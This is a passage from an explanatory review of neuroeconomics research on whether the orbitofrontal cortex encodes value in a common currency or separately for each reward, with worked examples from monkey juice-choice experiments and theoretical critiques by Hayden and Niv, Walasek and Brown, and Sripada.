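The rule also makes recordings harder to interpret. In Piantadosi and Hayden's simulation, the difference on whichever attribute the rule selected correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value, so a neuron that tracked only the selected attribute could look like a value neuron. Their proof covers only choices between two options, however, and they acknowledge that a rule based on a single attribute can fail with three.

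### Hayden and Niv's case

Hayden and Niv doubt the idea of a general value partly because people's preferences depend on how researchers measure them. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet asked a higher price to sell the second bet. If they had consulted a single stored value for each bet, both methods should have produced the same ranking. Preferences also shift when an experimenter draws attention to an item, although the item is worth no more than before. A defender of value could say that the item's value changed too. Hayden and Niv reply that if value can shift with every recent event, it adds nothing to an explanation based on the events alone.

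This evidence counts against stored, stable values more than against a currency that the brain computes anew for each choice. It also limits what the bundle experiment shows, because that experiment measured the monkeys' preferences in only one way. They might have ranked the bundles differently if they had needed to work for each one.

A utility function that fits one kind of choice may fail for another. Bernoulli's theory addressed a game that pays $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third and so on. Every possible toss adds 50 cents to the average payout, so the average is infinite, but people will not pay even $10 to play. Utility can explain this if it rises slowly enough with money, but Hayden and Niv note that a function that rises so slowly could not explain people's other choices.

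Hayden and Niv think people often use heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the information. *One-reason decision making in risky choice* (2008) describes one example, the priority heuristic for gambles. The chooser first compares the smallest amounts the gambles can pay. If these differ by more than about a tenth of the largest possible prize, the chooser takes the gamble with the higher smallest amount. If not, the chooser compares the probabilities of getting the smallest amount and, if these differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the gamble with the lower probability. Otherwise, the chooser takes the gamble with the larger prize.

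Suppose gamble A pays $50 with 90 per cent probability and $5 otherwise, while gamble B pays $100 with 50 per cent probability and $8 otherwise. The smallest amounts differ by $3, which is below the $10 threshold, so the chooser compares the chances of getting them. These are 10 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, so the chooser takes A. B pays more on average ($54 against $45.50), but someone using the heuristic never weighs money against probability, and would still choose A if B's prize were $1,000. Few people would, so a theory built on such rules must also explain when people abandon them.

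Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people compared all the options on one attribute at a time, as a heuristic would require, instead of evaluating each option as a whole. But *One-reason decision making in risky choice* found that people's choices depended on how many other features favoured the gamble that the priority heuristic selects. If people had based each choice on a single reason, the other features would have had no effect. The monkeys' indifference curves are also evidence against choosing by one liquid at a time, but not against adding up the differences between options.

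An animal could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv describe one way to do this, the actor-critic model. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. The actor strengthens its tendency to repeat an action that turns out better than expected, and weakens that tendency when the action turns out worse. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to press them. It always presses the third lever, which is one of the best, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

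Some human choices fit this account. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv review, people learned which of two symbols brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. The experimenters then paired the less rewarding symbol with the less punishing one. People tended to choose the less punishing symbol, although it sometimes brought punishment and the other sometimes brought reward. They had learned to favour it over its old partner and continued to favour it over the new one. A theory of value can explain this if people had learned each symbol's value relative to its partner. However, such values are no use for comparing symbols from different pairs, and a common currency is meant to make such comparisons possible.

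Learned tendencies adapt poorly to sudden changes in need. A monkey that has just drunk its fill of grape juice should immediately want less of it. But a learned tendency to choose grape would persist until new experience weakened it, unless the monkey had already learned different tendencies for when it is thirsty and when it is full.

### Options that share no scale

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that no universal scale of value exists. They hold that people compare options only with respect to a particular "covering value", such as a candidate's value as a teacher, and that this covering value depends on the goals or current state of the person choosing. Two covering values are incommensurable if no higher scale can compare them.

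In their example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has a research score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The university can easily pick the better researcher or the better teacher. But if research and teaching are incommensurable, there is no fact about whether a 22-point lead in research outweighs a 3-point deficit in teaching. The university can then only decide on one criterion or count how many criteria each candidate wins.

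Where covering values are incommensurable, knowing how much better one option is than another does not help to combine them, so Walasek and Brown expect people to rely on ranks. Ranks can produce cycles, as with these three apartments, where 1 is best:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose apartment 1 is better than apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 is better than apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 is better than apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who compares two apartments at a time and prefers the one that is better on more attributes will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can always avoid such inconsistencies while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown apply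 his theorem to a single person, with attributes in place of voters. They conclude that the inconsistencies in human choice are to be expected from a mind without a common currency.

Intransitive choices may not count against every theory of value. As Petracca (2022) points out in *The utility of goods or actions?*, Padoa-Schioppa's good-based model makes transitivity part of its definition of economic choice. Intransitive choices would therefore fall outside the model instead of refuting it. Petracca objects that this definition excludes too much.

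Walasek and Brown also cite evidence that the price people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. They argue that people with a common currency should find it easy to translate pain into money. The evidence is suggestive, but money can buy many things, so a person with little of it has good reason to value each dollar more.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron presents a harder case for Walasek and Brown. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept treatment without hesitation if it raised her risk of miscarriage by only 0.00001. Baron takes this to show that she can weigh one harm against the other. Walasek and Brown reply that a rule without trade-offs could produce the same choice. She might ignore any risk below some threshold. But if she would tolerate a larger risk for a more dangerous infection, the threshold itself would amount to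 a trade-off.

The monkeys' indifference curves are compatible with Walasek and Brown's account, which allows trade-offs within one covering value. Grape juice and blackcurrant juice may share such a value, either quenching thirst or tasting sweet. A better test would offer bundles of dry food and water to monkeys that are both hungry and thirsty, because smooth, stable curves for those bundles would be hard to explain with ranks alone.

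### Sripada's reply

Sripada argues that a common currency can operate in processes its critics have not examined, such as learning. In the actor-critic model, the signal that strengthens or weakens an action depends on the total reward received, which can include rewards as different as food and safety. The same is true of policy-gradient methods, which engineers use to train AI systems. Sripada concludes that an animal learning in these ways uses a common currency while it learns, even if it no longer uses one when it chooses.

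He also distinguishes competition between options from competition between systems in the brain. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system selects B without assigning values. The brain cannot compare these outputs directly, but it can compare the systems by how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. Sripada calls this meta-level valuation and uses it to explain how people choose heuristics. He cites a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths that learns how well each strategy performs on each kind of problem, after subtracting a penalty for time and effort. The model explained people's choice of strategy better than three simpler alternatives, though Sripada says the evidence as a whole is not decisive. He concedes that once people have adopted a heuristic, they do not choose among the options directly by value.

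Fixed utilities cannot easily explain context effects. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. Adding a candidate who closely resembles A takes votes mainly from A. Sripada replies that fixed utilities are a concept from economics, whereas the brain assembles values during the choice, as attention moves from one attribute to another. Attention to personality raises the values of both A and the similar candidate, so they split the wins between them, while attention to work ethic raises only B's value.

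These replies support a broad claim, that comparisons of amounts of value shape much of human behaviour. This is weaker than the original claim, that the brain places the options themselves on one scale and their positions drive the choice. An actor with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 has no such scale when it chooses. Sripada argues that a learned policy still conveys information about value because it identifies the best action. But he requires a common currency to register how much better one option is than another, and these tendencies do not. A value attached to the habit system does not show whether juice and food share a code. Rolls can also accept a general signal during learning, as his vitamin example shows.

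The reply to context effects keeps a common currency at the moment of choice, but it gives up the simplicity that made the "How else?" argument attractive. If an option's value depends on its competitors and on where attention falls, the brain cannot rely on one stored number per option. Sripada's version is also harder to test, because a currency missing from the choice might still appear in learning or in the selection of a strategy. He answers that each of his proposed mechanisms could prove false, and that the common-currency view would fail if most of them did.

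### Why behaviour cannot separate a common scale from a common currency

Three hypothetical animals choose between the melon and the bread. The first computes a general value for each option. The second finds the difference between the options for each reward, then adds the differences. The third keeps food value and water value in separate neurons, which send their signals directly to two competing pools, one for each option. Each animal then drinks until the melon's water value falls from 5 to 1.

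| Animal | Thirsty | After drinking |
|---|---|---|
| General values | 9 against 6: melon | 5 against 6: bread |
| Differences added up | −2 + 5 = +3: melon | −2 + 1 = −1: bread |
| Separate inputs to the pools | 4 and 5 against 6: melon | 4 and 1 against 6: bread |

The animals switch at the same point. They would also produce the same indifference curves and make equally transitive choices. If the same amount of noise affected each comparison, they would make mistakes equally often. Trade-offs reveal only the relative sizes of the values being compared, not whether the same neurons encode the value of food and the value of water, or whether the brain adds the two values before comparing the options.

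Response times and eye movements can provide evidence against some procedures, such as a rule that considers only one attribute. They are much less useful for distinguishing the first animal from the third, since neurons that encode different rewards separately can be just as fast as neurons that encode them together. An experimenter could distinguish these animals by recording from their neurons before they choose. In the first animal, some neurons would respond equally to a unit of food value and a unit of water value, whereas in the third, each neuron that feeds the competing pools would respond to only one of the two.

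## Single neurons in monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from 931 OFC neurons in two macaques that were choosing between juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one particular juice, as Rolls's account requires. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, as expected of a common currency. Proponents of either view can cite this experiment, so the dispute depends largely on which neurons contribute to the decision and which reflect its result.

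### The juice-choice task

At the start of each trial, the monkey looks at a point in the centre of a screen. Two sets of coloured squares then appear, one on each side, representing the two offers. The colour indicates the juice, and the number of squares indicates the number of drops. After a delay, the monkey chooses a juice by moving its eyes to one of two targets, and receives that juice. The juices change sides from trial to trial, so the experimenters can separate the effect of a juice from the effect of its position.

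Juice A is the one the monkey prefers when offered one drop of each, and juice B is the other. The experimenters vary the number of drops of each juice until they find the ratio at which the monkey picks each juice half the time. If the monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three of B, then one drop of A is worth three drops of B to it, written 1A = 3B.

The monkey switches gradually from one juice to the other around this point. *Neuronal activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between three options* (Barretto-García, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa, 2024) describes such choices with a formula. For two juices, the chance of choosing B is V_B^η / (V_A^η + V_B^η), where V_A and V_B are the values of the offers and η measures how reliably the monkey takes the higher-valued offer. The table uses one drop of B as the unit of value and sets η to 4.

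| Offers | Value of A offer | Value of B offer | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A against 1B | 3 | 1 | 1% |
| 1A against 2B | 3 | 2 | 16% |
| 1A against 3B | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1A against 4B | 3 | 4 | 76% |
| 1A against 6B | 3 | 6 | 94% |

The exchange rate applies only to one monkey in one session, so the experimenters estimate it in every session. They also assume that value is proportional to the number of drops, so two drops of A are worth 6.

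### Offer value, chosen value and chosen juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then asked which variable best explained each neuron's firing rate. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that three kinds of variable explained the recordings significantly better than the many others tested, including the total value of the two offers, the difference between their values, and the value of the rejected offer.

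An offer value neuron tracks the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. A chosen value neuron tracks the value of whatever the monkey chooses. A chosen juice neuron, called a taste neuron in the original paper, fires at one rate when the monkey chooses juice A and at another when it chooses juice B, regardless of the amount.

The next table shows how imaginary neurons of each kind would respond on four trials. The value neurons fire 5 spikes per second, plus 2 more for each unit of value. Real OFC neurons also respond roughly linearly to value, although some fire less as value rises.

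| Neuron | 1A against 6B, takes B | 2A against 3B, takes A | 1A against 1B, takes A | 1A against 2B, takes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer value A | 11 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Offer value B | 17 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Chosen value | 17 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Chosen juice A | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The offers are worth 3 and 6 on the first trial, and 6 and 3 on the second. The two offer value neurons swap firing rates, while the chosen value neuron fires at 17 on both trials because the monkey gets 6 units of value each time. The monkey gets six drops of B on one trial and two drops of A on the other, so the chosen value neuron cannot be responding to the volume of liquid.

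These two trials would not distinguish a chosen value neuron from one that tracked total value, since the offers add up to 9 on both. The last two trials do, because the total rises from 4 to 5 while the monkey takes one drop of A each time and the chosen value neuron's response stays at 11.

The offer value neurons fit Rolls's description well. Each one responds to a single reward, and the experimenters can express both juices' values in the same unit. Within this task, the chosen value neuron has all the properties of a common currency. The same cell encodes the value of both juices, equal values of A and B produce equal signals, and its firing rate doesn't indicate which juice the monkey chose. The OFC as a whole keeps that information because the chosen juice neurons encode it. This is the side-by-side arrangement from the first section, with separate cells for value and identity.

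Rolls uses results like these to argue that the OFC represents value in a form suited to economic decisions. He writes that its neurons reflect the quality of a good multiplied by the amount available. If A has a quality of 3 and B a quality of 1, two drops of A (2 × 3) and six drops of B (6 × 1) both have a value of 6. This description fits offer value and chosen value neurons equally well, but chosen value neurons are hard to reconcile with his statement that the OFC does not convert rewards to a common currency. He can still maintain that the decision itself uses reward-specific values, provided that the chosen value signal comes after the decision.

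### Before and after the choice

The firing of a chosen value neuron depends on which juice the monkey chooses. When offered one drop of A or four drops of B, the monkey usually takes B, worth 4, but sometimes takes A, worth 3. The neuron fires more when the monkey takes B, although the offers are identical. Because this signal already reflects the choice, it cannot be one of the inputs that the brain compares to make that choice.

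The chosen value signal appears early, however. Barretto-García and colleagues divided each trial into half-second windows and found that chosen value was the most common variable in the first two, when the monkeys were probably deciding. Signals for the chosen juice became dominant just before the juice arrived. A monkey can compare two offers and choose one within half a second, so windows of this length cannot show whether the chosen value signal came before or after the choice. A neuron that computed the larger of the two values before the choice would also look much like a chosen value neuron, because monkeys usually take the larger value. The two kinds of neuron can be distinguished only on trials where the monkey takes the lesser offer, and these are rare unless the values are close.

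One explanation is that chosen value neurons are part of the machinery of comparison. Aldo Rustichini and Padoa-Schioppa simulated an attractor network like the one Rolls uses, with offer values as its inputs. The pools that competed behaved like chosen juice neurons, and the inhibitory neurons they shared behaved much like chosen value neurons. If the OFC works this way, a signal that means the same for both juices takes part in the decision, but only by suppressing all the pools alike. (*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* also reports offer value, chosen value and choice neurons in artificial networks trained on similar tasks.)

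Neurons outside the OFC also encode chosen value. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices under variable action costs* (2021) compared the OFC with the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in the same monkeys doing the same task. Soon after the offers appeared, 14.3 per cent of OFC neurons and 13.7 per cent of cingulate neurons encoded chosen value. Later in the delay, the shares were 10.5 per cent in the OFC and 20.1 per cent in the cingulate. Only OFC neurons encoded offer values, and only cingulate neurons encoded the location of the chosen offer and the target of the eye movement.

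The taste cortex shows a similar pattern. According to *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice*, separate groups of neurons there represented the flavour, quantity and value of the juice the monkey chose, but the area did not systematically represent the offers. The value signal arose soon after the offers appeared, long before any juice reached the tongue. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Rolls's scheme, in which the taste cortex identifies a taste and value first arises in the OFC. But Rolls's proposed order of processing could still be right if the OFC or another area sends the result of the decision back to the taste cortex.

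The pattern across areas suggests that the brain uses reward-specific values to choose and then distributes a more general signal of expected gain. Such a signal would help the animal learn by letting it compare the value it expected with the value it received. That would support Sripada's claim that a common currency operates in learning more strongly than his claim that one drives choice.

It is harder to establish from recordings whether offer value neurons provide the input to the decision. Suppose a monkey repeatedly chooses between one drop of A and three of B, and takes each half the time. By chance, an offer value A neuron will fire a little more on some trials than on others. If the neuron contributes to the decision, the monkey should take A slightly more often when it fires more. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions*,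 found that this relationship is weak. That is not strong evidence against the idea, because if thousands of neurons contribute, each can have only a small effect. The strength of the relationship also depends on how correlated the neurons' random fluctuations are. Electrical stimulation provides a more direct test, and *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that weak currents in the OFC raised the value of individual offers.

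### Is it value or the number of drops?

In the original task, the value of juice A is always three times the number of drops of A, so a neuron that tracked the number of drops of A would be indistinguishable from an offer value A neuron. This ambiguity does not affect chosen value neurons, which respond alike to two drops of A and six of B, but the evidence for reward-specific value comes from the offer value neurons.

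Barretto-García and colleagues addressed the problem by making delivery of the juice uncertain. Two monkeys chose among up to three juices, each shown as part of a disc. The colour indicated the flavour, the radius the quantity, and the filled angle the probability of getting any juice. The experimenters calculated the value of an offer as ρ × p^γ × q, where ρ is the worth of a drop of that juice, p the probability, q the quantity and γ the monkey's attitude to risk.

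For a monkey with γ = 0.5, a 25 per cent chance of four drops is worth as much as two certain drops of the same juice, because 0.25^0.5 × 4 = 2. The gamble yields only one drop on average, so a neuron would respond to it as it does to one certain drop if it tracked the average amount, and as it does to two if it tracked value.

Among 1,466 OFC neurons, offer value explained the responses better than the average amount did, so the neurons reflect something about what the monkey wants, beyond what the screen shows. But the result concerns the monkey's attitude to risk more than its preference for one juice over another. Within a session, ρ multiplies every value of a given juice by the same constant, so a neuron that responds only to that juice would fit equally well with any ρ.

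The experiment also found the three types in choices with three options. Before the outcome, the variables that best explained the recordings included an offer value and a chosen juice signal for each juice, along with a single chosen value. Reward-specific inputs require another set of neurons for each additional juice, whereas one set of chosen value neurons can represent the value of any of them.

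### The other juice on the menu

In a second experiment, published in print in 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad paired three juices in different combinations to test whether offer value neurons encode a juice's value relative to the alternative. They found that neurons encoding the value of one juice did so independently of the juice offered against it, a property they called menu invariance.

Suppose a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as three drops of B, and one drop of B as much as two drops of C. If one drop of B is worth 1 unit, two drops of B are worth 2 units, whether the alternative is one drop of A (3 units) or two drops of C (1 unit). A menu-invariant neuron for B fires at the same rate in both cases. A neuron that encoded the value of B minus the value of the other juice would signal −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

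The good-based model cannot explain why choices are transitive without this property. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and so doesn't need to reconsider the salmon when ordering the lobster.

Transitive choice does not require a general value signal, though. Three sets of neurons, one for each juice, are enough if each set gives its juice a stable value and the decision circuit weighs the sets consistently. Menu invariance therefore removes one possible reason for preferring a common currency to reward-specific values. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that people make systematically intransitive choices under carefully designed conditions, and that it is not yet known whether menu invariance breaks down in those conditions.

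### A scale that stretches

Neurons in the OFC show range adaptation, meaning that their firing rates span roughly the same range whatever range of values is currently on offer. Without this adaptation, a neuron would have to represent the values of both ice creams and cars on one fixed scale. Because a neuron can fire only so fast, the difference between two ice creams would then barely change its firing rate.

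Padoa-Schioppa showed this in 2009 for both offer value and chosen value neurons, and Shunsuke Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar effect in a different task. Neurons begin to adapt from one trial to the next but take at least ten to twenty trials to adapt fully. Adaptation also varies between cells. In Kobayashi's experiment, only about a quarter of the value neurons showed a statistically significant change in sensitivity when tested individually.

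Range adaptation accounts for an older finding that seemed to conflict with menu invariance. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported OFC neurons that seemed to signal which of two rewards a monkey preferred. The neurons responded strongly to a moderately liked food when it was paired with a worse one, and weakly when it was paired with a better one. Each pair was used for a block of many trials. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that the neurons adapted to the range of values in each block and encoded amounts of value rather than ranks.

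Adaptation creates a difficulty for a common scale. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes each offer value neuron's sensitivity as inversely proportional to the range of values on offer. Suppose that juice A comes in up to two drops and juice B in up to six, and that the value of each ranges from 0 to 6 units. If the neurons for each juice can add up to 30 spikes per second, they add 5 per unit of value. If the experimenter then offers up to four drops of A, its range doubles to 12 units, and the A neurons add only 2.5 spikes per second per unit while the B neurons still add 5.

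| A choice between 1A (worth 3) and 2B (worth 2) | Spikes added by A neuron | Spikes added by B neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A ranges up to two drops | 15 | 10 |
| A ranges up to four drops | 7.5 | 10 |

When the experimenters changed the ranges of the offers, the monkeys' preferences did not shift. If a monkey had chosen whichever juice's neurons fired faster, it would have taken A before the change and B after it. Its exchange rate would have fallen from 1A = 3B to 1A = 1.5B only because larger offers of A had become available. The decision circuit must therefore compensate, for instance by giving twice as much weight to each spike from the A neurons.

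The juices compete on a common scale, but the firing rates of offer value neurons alone do not provide it. Padoa-Schioppa's 2009 recordings support this, because offer value neurons had the same range of firing rates whether they encoded the monkey's preferred juice or the other one. Rolls's argument requires the values of different rewards to have comparable effects on the decision, and the monkeys' steady preferences show that they do. His stronger claim, that the OFC represents each reward on the same scale, holds only if "the OFC" includes the step that corrects for adaptation.

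Adaptation causes less trouble for chosen value neurons within a single context because each neuron responds to both juices. When it adapts, its responses to A and B shrink together, so equal values still produce equal signals. Between contexts, however, the same firing rate can represent different values. It might mean 6 units of value in the morning and 12 in the afternoon, and a cell that received only this signal could not distinguish the two. If a common currency has to mean the same thing on every occasion, as money roughly does, these neurons do not carry one.

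### Values attached to costs and places

Neurons that tracked the value of one option, whichever juice it contained, would be better evidence for a common currency in the decision than chosen value neurons are. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* (2019) may have found such neurons. The monkeys again chose between juices, but one offer required a longer eye movement. Colour indicated the juice and a symbol indicated the length of the movement, and either juice could come with either length.

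The experimenters recorded from 786 OFC neurons. Some encoded the value of a particular juice, as before. To their surprise, others seemed to encode the value of the offer with a particular cost. If juice A is worth 6 and comes with the high cost on one trial, and juice B is worth 6 and comes with the high cost on the next, a neuron encoding the value of the high-cost offer would respond equally on both trials. Its response would depend on the value of that one offer, whichever juice it was and whichever offer the monkey chose.

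These neurons resemble the pools for left and right cups that a network needs when both cups contain the same juice. Their existence suggests that the brain may attach values to whatever feature distinguishes the options and matters for the task, rather than always organising offers by reward. The evidence is not decisive, because "value of the high-cost offer" can fit a neuron's activity better than any other variable even if the neuron responds more strongly to one juice than to an equal value of the other. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the neuron's sensitivity to the two juices directly.

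Location seems to matter much less than juice or cost in the monkey OFC. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2014), from a different laboratory, tested neurons in the same part of the OFC with targets at 81 positions and three juices. The direction of the eye movement had no detectable effect, but the juice affected 65 per cent of neurons in one monkey and 54 per cent in the other. Those percentages are probably too high, since the experimenters tested each neuron in many short time windows, which makes false positives more likely. A response that differs between juices could also reflect the monkey's preference among them rather than their identity.

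Some findings are evidence against the claim that OFC values belong to goods. Barretto-García and colleagues needed the position of the chosen offer to explain the activity of some of their neurons. Satoshi Tsujimoto and colleagues found OFC neurons that fired differently at the end of a trial depending on whether the monkey had just looked left or right. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the two targets in that task differed only in being on the left or right, so the neurons may have been encoding the identity of the chosen target and not its place. The reply is reasonable, but if a place counts as a good whenever the task makes it important, few recordings could contradict the claim.

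Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice the same kind of choice between juices and found groups of neurons for the values of individual options, the choice and the chosen value. These neurons represented the options by location, as left and right, instead of as juice A and juice B, so a neuron for the value of the left offer has to respond to either juice. Mice are a doubtful guide to the primate OFC, but they show that an animal can choose between juices in an orderly way when its neurons represent the options' values by location.

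### Offers in sequence

When both offers appear together, experimenters cannot easily tell when the brain evaluates each one. Showing them one after the other spreads the evaluation over time. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022) compared the two arrangements in the same sessions. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less accurately, tended to favour the second offer, and favoured their preferred juice more than when the offers appeared together.

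Each effect arose at a different stage. Accuracy fell because offer value signals were weaker. The bias towards the second offer arose while the brain was comparing the values, and the extra preference for the better juice arose after the comparison. Explaining every choice by the values of the options would require treating all these effects as changes in value.

Economists infer values from choices and then use those values to explain the choices. Neuronal recordings can reduce this circularity by providing a second measurement of value. If a chosen value neuron adds 6 spikes for each drop of A and 2 for each drop of B, then the neuronal exchange rate is 1A = 3B, whatever rate the monkey's choices imply. If the choices imply 1A = 3.5B while the neurons still imply 1A = 3B, the experimenters can conclude that something other than value has affected the choices. This method needs a neuron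 that responds to both juices. Two offer value neurons could not provide an exchange rate, because one spike may not represent the same amount of value in each. Some circularity remains, since researchers identify value neurons in the first place by their match with choices.

Other experiments with sequential offers found signals not seen in the original juice-choice task. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two pictures in turn, each standing for a value. When the second picture appeared, many OFC neurons encoded the difference between the two values. In the juice-choice task, this difference had explained the recordings less well than offer value, chosen value and chosen juice. This may be because a monkey that already knows the first value can compare the two as soon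 as the second picture appears.

Perkins and Rich's results challenge the juice-choice account more seriously. They showed each attribute of an option with its own cue and used an eye tracker to find out which cue the monkey was looking at. OFC neurons tracked the attribute the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes. In a commentary on the experiment, *Compare first, evaluate later*, Hayden (2025) notes that neuroeconomists have assumed for 25 years that the brain combines an option's attributes into one value before comparing options. He argues that the results show the reverse order in the OFC, with comparison coming first. This would be like the earlier example of comparing the melon and the bread one attribute at a time.

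The two sets of results may differ because the tasks displayed the offers differently. In the juice-choice task, the same coloured squares show both flavour and amount, so the monkey takes in the whole offer at once. With separate cues, it is more likely to look from one attribute to another. If the display determines whether the OFC encodes whole offers or single attributes, then the brain has more than one way of choosing, and offer value neurons may arise from tasks that present each offer as a unit.

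### Attention and arousal

A monkey that expects a large drink is likely to be more alert, pay more attention and move more briskly. John O'Doherty argued in 2014 that a signal correlated with value may instead represent one of the many other things that rise and fall with value.

General arousal explains offer value neurons poorly. If a monkey becomes more excited whenever a good drink is available, increasing either juice should affect a neuron that tracks excitement. But an offer value A neuron responds when the A offer improves, not when the B offer does.

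Attention to one juice is a better candidate, since six drops may attract more attention than one. But attention is limited, so a strong competing offer should reduce it. Suppose that one drop of A is worth three drops of B, and that each offer attracts attention in proportion to its share of the total value. One drop of A then gets 75 per cent of the monkey's attention against one drop of B (3 out of 4) and 33 per cent against six (3 out of 9). A neuron that tracked attention to A would fire much less in the second case, whereas an offer value A neuron fires equally in both. Menu invariance is evidence against this explanation for the same reason.

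Arousal could explain the responses of chosen value neurons, which most resemble a common currency, far more easily than those of the other types. The monkey expects 6 units of value whether it has chosen six drops of B or two drops of A, so it should be equally aroused on both trials. Arousal would therefore produce the same responses as a common currency, and these responses would not depend on the type of juice.

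Some chosen value neurons fire less as value rises, but this is only weak evidence against the arousal explanation, because arousal could suppress some neurons and excite others. Punishments provide a better test, as they do for salience. A neuron that fires more than usual before juice and less than usual before an unpleasant puff of air cannot simply be tracking arousal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite recordings in which OFC neurons encoded both positive and negative values, but the monkeys in the juice-choice task received only rewards, so the test has not separated value from arousal in that task's chosen value neurons.

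Perkins and Rich's findings suggest another role for attention. If attention selects which attribute an OFC neuron evaluates, it is part of how the OFC represents value, and experimenters who do not measure it will average together signals about different attributes. In the juice-choice task, the monkeys kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while they considered the offers, so there is no direct record of where their attention went.

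### Are the types real?

The experimenters label each neuron with the variable that best explains its responses. This method will produce distinct groups from any data. A neuron whose firing rate depended 60 per cent on chosen value and 40 per cent on the value of juice A would get the label "chosen value". If most neurons were mixtures like this, few neurons in the OFC would encode only a common-currency value or only a reward-specific one.

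Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, developed a way to test whether the neurons form distinct types or a continuum. They grouped the neurons once by the similarity of their responses alone, without reference to value or choice, and once by the variables that experimenters had proposed. They then measured how well the two groupings agreed, correcting for chance agreement. If the types are real, neurons should fall into the same groups both times. A continuum would have no natural boundaries for the first method to find, so its groups should have little to do with the proposed variables. Their analysis supported distinct types.

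Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from OFC neurons while monkeys weighed costs against benefits. Instead of sorting the neurons, they looked for weighted sums of the whole population's activity. One sum tracked value, another the choice and another the expected outcome. A later cell could extract any of these, as with the mixed pair of neurons in the first section. The dispute between Rolls and Sripada depends less on whether single neurons are pure than on whether such a sum tracks value in the same way for different rewards and whether the decision uses it.

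Recent work in mice suggests that some conclusions do not depend on the sorting. An earlier study, which allowed each neuron at most one variable, found that different layers of the mouse OFC represent different decision variables and identified layer 5, a deep layer, as the likely site of the comparison. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, repeated the analysis with a method that let each neuron combine several variables and kept only the variables that improved the fit. They found the same organisation across layers.

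### How unlike are two juices?

Apple juice and grape juice are both sweet drinks that a thirsty monkey wants. A neuron that responds equally to two drops of one and six of the other may therefore encode only the value of drinks, and might not respond at all to dry food, warmth or grooming. If so, it would still be reward-specific, with the reward defined as drinks rather than one particular juice.

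Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which OFC neurons combined the amount of juice with its probability, its delay or the effort needed to get it. Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson, for example, found that a larger amount and a longer delay had opposite effects on the same neurons, as expected if the neurons track value.

In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (2026), Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo ran a more exact test in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that exchanges signals with the OFC. The continuity axiom, one of the rules behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, requires that if a monkey prefers a large drink to a medium one and a medium one to a small one, it values some gamble between the large and small drinks exactly as much as the medium drink. The experimenters found such gambles for two macaques,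 then showed the animals cues for probability and amount in a task without choices. Neurons that responded to both kinds of cue gave equal responses to options that the monkeys had valued equally when choosing.

These results show that single neurons can put amount and probability on one scale, even when the monkey has nothing to choose. But amount, probability, delay and effort are all features of a reward, and the reward in these experiments was still a drink. Experimenters can tell whether a neuron tracks the value of drinks or value in general only by replacing one of the juices with a reward that meets a different need, or by testing a monkey that has had enough to drink but still wants something else.

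## Single neurons tested with satiety and with unlike rewards

Reward-specific satiety lets experimenters change a food's value to a monkey without changing the food. Researchers have used it to test OFC neurons since the 1980s. They have also compared juice with rewards that meet no bodily need, such as pictures of other monkeys, and with punishments.

### Filling up on one food

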